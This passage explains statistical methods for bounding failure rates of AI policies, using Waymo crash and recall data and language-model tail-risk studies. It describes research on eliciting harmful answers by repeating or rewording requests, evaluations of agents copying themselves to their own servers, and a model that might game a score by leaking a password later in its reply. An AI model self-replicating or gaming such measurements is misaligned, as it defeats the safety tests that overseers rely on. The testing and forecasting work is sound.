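Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a tester to express prior knowledge as a complete distribution. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how, in software engineering, someone has to convert the precautions taken, the checks applied and the qualifications of the staff into a probability for every possible value of p. Convenient formulas make this easier, but they add beliefs that nobody can defend. A tester can instead state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable prior that fits them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early paper on this method, now called conservative Bayesian inference.

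Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars. The tester states a single belief, that there is a probability θ that p is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The tester then wants to know how confident to be, after n clean rollouts, that p is below a less ambitious limit L. In the least favourable prior, a policy that meets the goal only just meets it, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good policy. A policy that misses the goal has a p just above L, which makes a clean record as likely as possible for a bad one. The confidence that p is below L is then at least

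θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

Suppose the highest acceptable failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. A tester who is 90% sure beforehand that the policy meets the goal needs about 830 clean rollouts to be 95% confident that it is within the limit, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary bound. A tester who is only 10% sure needs about 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the number of test miles required for driverless cars, though those numbers are far larger.

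A strong prior therefore saves a lot of testing, but it needs supporting evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely, which engineers can check by conventional methods. If the evidence justified a prior confidence of only 10% instead of the assumed 90%, the same 830 clean rollouts would guarantee only 19% confidence.

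The method also cannot support a claim that p is below the goal ε, however many clean rollouts there are, because the least favourable prior puts no probability there. If the tester assumes that p cannot be less than one in a million, one failure raises the number of rollouts needed from 830 to about 7,700, compared with 4,742 for the ordinary bound. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a good policy is now nearly perfect and would hardly ever have produced that failure.

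### Repeated cases and repaired policies

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester draws every rollout independently from the distribution the claim is about, that the policy stays the same throughout, that the tester decides in advance when to stop, and that the choice of which record to report doesn't depend on the results. In practice, testers often violate these assumptions.

Independence fails when rollouts are near copies of one another. Suppose a tester runs 100 rollouts from each of 30 random starting states, for 3,000 in total. If the policy and the simulator involve little randomness, the 100 rollouts from each state will be much alike. A clean record then bounds p at about 9.5%, the bound for 30 independent rollouts, instead of 0.1%. The same problem arises when a tester writes 3,000 tasks for a language-model agent by changing the names and dates in 30 templates.

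Retesting a repaired policy on the same cases can give a bound that is too low. Suppose a policy fails 2% of the time, and six of 300 random test cases end in failure. The developer trains the policy until it passes those six, then reruns all 300 and sees no failures. The formula now gives an upper bound of 1%. But if the policy has learned only those six cases, out of a practically endless supply, it still fails about 2% of the time. Only a test on fresh cases can show whether the repair carries over to cases outside the original test.

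Repeating the original test may not be enough, even with fresh cases. Littlewood and Wright argue that an early failure suggests the whole system is of lower quality, so once a test has failed they require 6,635 tests in total. If the reactor software fails on its 1,000th test, the repaired version must pass another 5,635, more than the original 4,602. If it fails on the last test, it needs only 2,033 more. Their calculation assumes that the repair introduces no new fault, which is risky for a neural network because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair. A cautious tester could count only rollouts since the last change and require at least as many as in the original test, or more after an early failure.

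Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far a record carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version in the earlier example has passed its 830 rollouts. If the tester is certain the new version is no worse, the new version needs no rollouts. If the tester is 99% certain, it needs about 240, and if the tester is 80% certain, about 2,200. The last figure is higher than 830 because the tester's strong prior belief was about the old version, and applies to the new version only if the new version is no worse.

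### Stopping when the results look good

A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a failure-free record of any length they want. For a policy that fails 2% of the time, getting 300 failure-free rollouts in a row takes about 21,000 rollouts on average, which a fast simulator can run quickly. Reporting only the last 300 would give a bound of 1%, half the true failure probability.

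Milder forms of this are common. Jiang and Yang checked their approval rule after every rollout, which gives a policy several chances to pass. With their settings, a policy is approved if it has no failures in the first 58 rollouts or at most one in the first 92. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time, and so misses the requirement, has about a 7.8% chance of passing in one of these ways, compared with 5.1% if the tester checks only at rollout 58. The stopping rule would not affect the probabilities Jiang and Yang calculate if the uniform prior accurately described the policies under test, but few testers can be sure that their prior is accurate. Jiang and Yang also acknowledge that they did not measure how often their procedure approves bad policies.

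Testers who want to look at interim results can allow for this in advance. With five planned looks, they can use 99% confidence at each, which keeps the total chance of a misleading bound to at most 5%. The bound after 300 clean rollouts is then 1.5% instead of 1%. Sequential methods let testers stop whenever they like but give a looser bound. One of these replaces α with α/(n + 1) in the zero-failure formula, which gives 2.9% after 300 clean rollouts.

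### Reporting the best checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of a policy at intervals, called checkpoints, and often release the one that does best in tests. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each of which fails 3% of the time, and a developer tests each of them 100 times. The chance that a given checkpoint shows no failures is

0.97^100 = 0.048

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

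1 − (1 − 0.048)^20 = 0.62

When 20 checkpoints each have a true failure probability of 3%, a developer who picks one with a clean record and applies the usual formula will report an upper bound of 2.95%, which is slightly too low. This happens 62% of the time, although the stated chance of error is 5%, because any of the 20 can have a clean record by luck.

The simplest remedy is to use the first round of tests only to choose a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint again on fresh cases. It will fail at least once in 100 new rollouts about 95% of the time, and the bound from those rollouts is valid because the developer chose the checkpoint before running them.

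The developer can also correct for the number of comparisons by dividing α by 20. Each checkpoint then gets a bound at 99.75% confidence, and the chance that any of the 20 bounds is too low is at most 5%. This works even if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same cases, as checkpoints from one training run often do. But 100 clean rollouts now give a bound of 5.8%, and lowering it to 3% takes 197 per checkpoint, or 3,940 in all. Testing each checkpoint 100 times and then running 99 fresh rollouts on the chosen one takes 2,099, and gives the same 3% bound if all 99 are clean.

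## Good average records and failures in particular situations: driverless cars

An upper confidence bound on the failure probability p limits an average over all the situations in the test, so a policy can meet a strict bound and still fail often in a rare kind of situation. Driverless cars offer the largest public record for studying this. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage and crashes. It reports that the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. We can treat each mile as a short rollout, in which a failure is a crash of some stated severity.

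### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American average at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence gives

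n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

So the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. For 99% confidence, the same formula gives 422 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles.

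Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving the cars before releasing them. Waymo has since accumulated its mileage mostly by running a public service. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take about 42 years.

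The current total is very close to RAND's figure, but it doesn't support a claim about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. RAND's figure also applies only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The national average also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparisons cover only city streets, where the human death rate may be different.

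Waymo's researchers also produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and putting the driving software into simulations of them. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging, but the test contained only crashes that human drivers had already had, so it could not show fatal mistakes that only software would make.

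### Why the evidence on injuries is stronger

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same mileage provides much stronger evidence about them. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes for data through June 2026. The last column treats the human rate as exactly known, which makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
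|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

With 183 crashes, chance alone could plausibly move the count by about 15% in either direction. With three, the plausible range runs from less than one crash to almost nine. The reduction in serious crashes is still well established, because even nine is far below 58. But deaths are even rarer. At RAND's average rate, human drivers would cause only about three in 271.3 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly would still have a 5% chance of causing none.

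A large percentage reduction can be based on little evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would be expected to have about ten such crashes over the same distance, and the chance that they would have none is roughly 1 in 20,000. In Atlanta, they would be expected to have about 1.9, and the chance of none is about 15%.

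### Matching the human drivers

The expected counts depend on which human drivers Waymo chooses for comparison. The company starts from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Some places are much more dangerous than others, so it then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive:

matched human rate = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)

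Human crash rates vary widely between cities. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the matched streets of Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The average across all five cities, weighted by Waymo's mileage, is 3.77. If Waymo had compared its Phoenix driving with San Francisco's human drivers, its cars would have looked far safer than they are.

Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to 74%, so Waymo's rate would still be well below the human one.

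The mileage data also cannot be used to adjust the comparison for time of day, and human drivers crash more often late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate does not show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. Each release is in effect a different policy, so a fault introduced by a new one may barely show in a total made up mostly of miles driven by older releases.

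### A second analysis and one odd city

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even minor collisions to NHTSA, while people often didn't report theirs to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

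The researchers had to use judgement in deciding which crashes to keep, but only a very large error could reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. If the researchers had kept 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still have been 52%.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, but IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small. If, for example, the cars there had five crashes when 4.8 were expected, the 95% confidence interval would run from 66% fewer crashes than human drivers to 143% more, so the result would be compatible with cars that were much safer or much more dangerous.

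Later data from Austin look much better. Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 84% below the matched human rate across 21 million miles there. The measures differ because IIHS also counted crashes that caused only property damage, but the later data suggest that the earlier figure was mostly noise.

Waymo's safety record varies by type of crash more than chance would explain. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many of them the software could have prevented.

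### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, several of Waymo's cars drove past buses that were doing this. Waymo attributed the behaviour, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

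The first known case came on 22 September. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The Robot Report notes that Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles in the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

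At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The trace shows a failure of the whole service, including its human staff, but does not by itself show that the November update failed.

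On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

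The later incidents refute any claim that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses, but they don't show that the update made no difference. The first known incident came about eight weeks before the update was finished, and the query came almost a year after. If the cars had passed 10 stopped buses in the first eight weeks and 20 in the next 50, most incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. A proper comparison needs the number of incidents in each period and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

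Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Counting citations misses some failures. The first known incident, for example, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### More recalls in unusual situations

In late November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a solution. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

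An earlier NHTSA recall notice from 2026 describes the same kind of failure, in which cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Another earlier NHTSA notice concerns cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it.

Waymo's crash figures are compatible with both the school-bus incidents described in the 2025 recall and the freeway incidents in the latest one. The cars hit nothing, so none of the incidents counted as a crash, and the company's comparison excludes freeways anyway. A low crash rate on city streets is evidence about one safety property in one set of places, not evidence that the cars obey a school bus's stop arm.

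### How an average hides a rare situation

Even when the measure does count the failures that matter, a rare situation has little influence on the average. Suppose we sort rollouts into k kinds of situation. Let w₁ be the share of rollouts that belong to the first kind and p₁ the failure probability within it, and so on for the others. Then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

For example, suppose that one taxi trip in 5,000 meets a stopped school bus, and that the car illegally passes the bus on one such trip in five. On all other trips, it commits a violation of similar seriousness once in 10,000. The overall failure probability is

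p = (1/5,000 × 1/5) + (4,999/5,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.00014

That is 1.4 failures per 10,000 trips, which looks like a good record even though the car is 2,000 times more likely to fail on a trip with a school bus than on any other. Fixing the bus problem completely would lower the overall rate only to 1 in 10,000, and it would take a very large number of trips to detect that change.

An average can even improve while a new danger appears. Suppose the car used to handle school buses perfectly and failed on 1 in 10,000 other trips. A software release halves those failures but introduces the bus fault, and the overall rate drops from 1.0 to 0.9 failures per 10,000 trips. A developer who watched only that rate would conclude that the release had made the car safer. This would be true for the average passenger, but children getting off a bus would be in much more danger than before.

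The formula also shows how little an overall bound guarantees for one situation. No term in the sum can be negative, so w₁p₁ can't be larger than p, and therefore

p₁ ≤ p / w₁

After 30,000 clean trips, the upper confidence bound on p is 1 in 10,000. Dividing by 1/5,000, the share of trips that involve a school bus, gives an upper bound of 50% on the failure probability at school buses. Counting the bus trips directly lowers the bound only slightly, to 39%, because there would be only about six of them, all clean.

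### Sampling by situation

A tester can avoid this problem by choosing how many rollouts each kind of situation gets. If 300 simulated trips with a stopped school bus all go well, the failure probability in those simulations is below 1% at 95% confidence. On the road, it would take about 1.5 million random trips to meet that many stopped buses. If the car passes one bus in five, as in the example, even 30 simulated encounters would almost certainly include a failure.

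Waymo's engineers found the 2025 fault in a similar way, although only after the cars were on the road. They could not have found it by searching the crash figures, but they noticed that cars were passing school buses more often than before and investigated that category of event.

Testing each kind of situation separately gives a less precise estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose a tester can run 1,500 rollouts. If the tester draws them all at random and none fails, the upper bound on p, the overall failure probability, is 0.2% with 95% confidence. Suppose the tester instead runs 300 in each of five kinds of situation, and uses 99% confidence for each bound so that all five hold together with 95% confidence. If none of these rollouts fails, the bound is about 1.5% for each situation and also for the overall rate. Which test is better depends on whether the decision concerns total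 harm or the protection of people in each situation, and a developer with a fast simulator can run both. To calculate an overall rate from the separate results, the tester also has to know how common each situation is in service.

Choosing the categories is harder. "Stopped school bus" is an obvious one in hindsight, but the 2025 fault appeared only when the software also calculated that the car was in the way. If this happened in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the car then always drove on, a test with 300 random encounters would miss the fault 55% of the time. Dividing the category further could help, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a child is in the road, produce 1,024 combinations, and testing each with 300 rollouts would take more than 300,000 in total. Even then, the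 test would find the fault reliably only if one of the ten features separated the encounters that trigger it from the rest.

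## From the risk of one rollout to the risk of a whole deployment

A rare situation has little effect on a policy's average performance, but a policy that runs millions of times will encounter it often. Anyone deciding whether to release a policy therefore needs to know the risk over all its uses, which can be large even when the failure probability p of a single rollout is tiny.

### At least one failure in N uses

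We can treat each use in service as one more rollout. If the uses are independent, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 10,000, this gives

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 uses therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 uses. When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures. The table also uses p = 1/10,000.

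| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a language model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, but about 37% of days have none and 26% have two or more. A shop whose agent sometimes issues a wrong refund can estimate its losses by multiplying the average number of wrong refunds by the cost of a refund. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the average.

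Now suppose a developer wants that chance to stay below 1% over a million uses. The failure probability must then be no higher than

1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100 million

Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 300 million clean rollouts by the zero-failure bound, or about 300 for every use the developer expects. Even showing that the risk is below 50% would take 4.3 million. Running 300,000 rollouts in a fast simulator may be feasible for a policy that will run only 1,000 times, but no test can be several hundred times larger than the deployment of a chatbot that answers billions of queries.

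A Bayesian tester with a uniform prior needs fewer. After n clean rollouts, the chance that the next N are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

This is the rollout version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula for hours of operation. It gives a 99% probability of no failures in a million uses after about 99 million clean rollouts. That number is lower because the tester averages over all possible values of p instead of guarding against the highest plausible one, but it is still 99 times the size of the deployment.

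Releasing the policy gradually gives the developer a chance to notice the first failure and withdraw the policy before many more occur, but it doesn't change the probability of at least one failure in the first million uses.

### Users who repeat or reword a request

The formula does not require every use to be equally risky. If chance determines the starting states, only the average p matters. For a particular list of uses with failure probabilities p₁ to p_N, the chance of at least one failure is

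1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

But a user can also retry the same starting state many times. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small language models 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreak techniques. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%.

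Ten thousand answers per request also give the grader 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests that the model always handles safely. Olmo-3-7B's results suggest that false alarms were rarer than this. It had at least one flagged answer for only 17.9% of requests, and one false alarm in about 50,000 answers would be enough to explain all of those. If the grader was no more error-prone with Llama's answers, false alarms account for at most about a quarter of Llama's 74%.

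Rewording a request can raise the risk of a harmful answer even more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request that kept its meaning and didn't try to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording of a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 versions, the chance was 28%. A tester who samples thousands of answers to one wording could therefore badly underestimate the risk from users who try several.

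### When copies of a policy fail together

Uses of the same policy are often not independent. Unlike 10,000 human drivers, who have different habits, 10,000 copies of a driving policy have the same weights and usually run the same software. When a software release introduced the school-bus fault, every Waymo car that ran the release had it. Copies can also be affected by a shared external cause, such as a change to a website that they all consult.

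For example, suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day. On one day in 1,000, a website that every copy relies on shows wrong information, and each task on that day fails with probability 10%. On all other days, nothing fails. The average failure probability is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

which is the same as in the earlier example, and so is the average of 365 failures a year. But if the failures were independent, 63% of days would have at least one, and a day with ten would be very rare. With the shared cause, 99.9% of days have none, and a bad day has about 1,000. A support team that can put right one or two mistakes a day may not cope with 1,000 at once.

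A shared cause also makes a clean record much weaker evidence. The chance of a whole year without a bad day is

0.999^365 ≈ 0.69

After such a year, the operator has 3.65 million clean uses. If they were independent, the upper confidence bound on p would be less than 1 in a million, but the true average is more than 100 times higher. The operator has observed the website on only 365 days, which bounds the chance of a bad day at about 0.8%. If all 3.65 million uses had happened on one day, the operator would have observed the website only once.

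Dependence therefore lowers the chance of at least one failure for a given average p, but it raises the chance of harm when harm requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose a second copy of the agent checks each task, and harm occurs only if both copies fail. If their failures were independent, this would happen once in 100 million tasks. With the shared website, both fail on 1% of tasks on a bad day, or once in 100,000 tasks overall. The second copy still helps, but the risk is 1,000 times higher than the developer would get by multiplying the two averages.

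An undiscovered fault in the weights has a similar effect because all copies share it. If there is a 1% chance that a policy has a fault that makes it fail once in 100 uses, there is about a 99% chance that 10,000 uses will pass without a failure from that cause. But if the policy has the fault, about 100 of those uses will fail. The first failure in any copy is therefore strong evidence about all the others, and a good reason to stop them until someone has found the cause.

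### Forecasting from queries that nearly fail

Counting failures discards some of the information in a test. If each query is tried only once, one that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look the same as one that never does. Larger tests eventually have the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which estimate how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

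Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each test query comes to producing a failure, then extrapolate to a larger number of queries. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the distribution that the model will face in use.
2. Find each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is f(x) for a query x.
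3. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, −log(−log f(x)), which rises as f(x) rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. With 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among those n queries.

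The second step can reveal dangers that do not appear in any sampled answer. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can calculate its probability, even if it is one in a billion, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. If the behaviour can take many forms, the tester has to sample many answers and count how many show it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which the upper end of the line is straight. They give an informal argument for this choice and check it against data.

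As an illustration, suppose that the line fitted to 1,000 test queries puts the elicitation probability at 10^−6 for the top 1 query in 100 and at 10^−4 for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
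|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% |

One answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failure. Yet Jones and colleagues forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one query that produces the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. They also combine their forecasts with the formula for unequal risks to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once.

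### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of this pool and compared them with the results for a much larger part. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

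A wider set of trials used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the behaviour of four Claude models in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In these trials, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. By the same measure, forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20.

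The method's forecast for the worst query was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72%. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the first method errs on the cautious side. But 34% is far more than the 5% that a tester accepts with a 95% upper confidence bound. The forecast can help a developer decide which dangers to investigate first, but it isn't an upper bound on the risk.

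Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or of a keyword in it. Angell and colleagues criticise this measure as a hand-crafted stand-in for the real risk. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words, so its chance of giving them in some form may be much higher. But in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst query would draw the harmful information in more than half its answers.

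### Kinds of query that the test missed

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may find new uses for it. Testing on recent real queries would help, but only as long as people keep sending similar ones.

Even when the test and deployment distributions match, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would include about 100. If the common prompts are nothing like the rare ones, the ten highest test scores contain no information about the rare ones, and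 no line fitted to those scores could predict the failures.

They checked the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. With 44 test prompts, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

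These figures show the method at its weakest. Jones and colleagues always used more than 44 queries, and each factor comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was worst. Schwarzer and Niekum ran another experiment with a similar score and the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasting for deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but slightly too high with 5,000. A larger test seems to help, although a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether a given test is large enough.

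Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training can make the score a worse measure of danger, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply, where the leak doesn't affect the score. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in the training.

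### Harmful tasks made of several steps

Some harms occur only if an AI agent succeeds at a long series of steps. For example, developers test whether an agent can set up its own servers and copy itself to them. In these tests, completing the task is the harmful event, so a failed attempt is reassuring.

In a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini models, Phuong and colleagues divided tasks that agents rarely complete into ordered milestones. They tested each milestone ten times, each time preparing the computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 attempts. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700.

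Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse this record to find out what it implies for an agent that keeps trying. They use confidence bounds instead of a Bayesian prior, and set the confidence level at 97.5%. If the agent passes each milestone with the same probability q, the formula for the zero-failure bound, with successes in place of failures, gives an upper limit of

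q = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%

To complete the task without a mistake, the agent must pass all four milestones in a row. If the attempts are independent, its chance of doing so is

0.088^4 ≈ 1 in 16,600

Unequal probabilities that fit the record equally well would give a lower product. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would only bound the chance of completing it at 8.8%. Testing the milestones separately gives a much lower bound because the tester multiplies four probabilities, which is valid only under certain assumptions.

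### What the agent loses when it fails

A deployed agent may make many attempts, and its chance of eventually completing the task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a milestone as one attempt. In one version of their model, any failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row. In another, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so it needs only four successes in total. The table shows the chance of completion in both cases if q is 8.8% at every milestone.

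| Attempts | Every failure erases all progress | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.26% | 65% |
| 185 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the highest acceptable chance of completion is 1%. If every failure erases all progress, a run of four successes could start at any of the first B − 3 of B attempts. The chance of such a run starting at each one is at most 1 in 16,600, so the total chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This calculation is slightly too cautious, because the agent can start a new run only at the first milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a computer-assisted proof.

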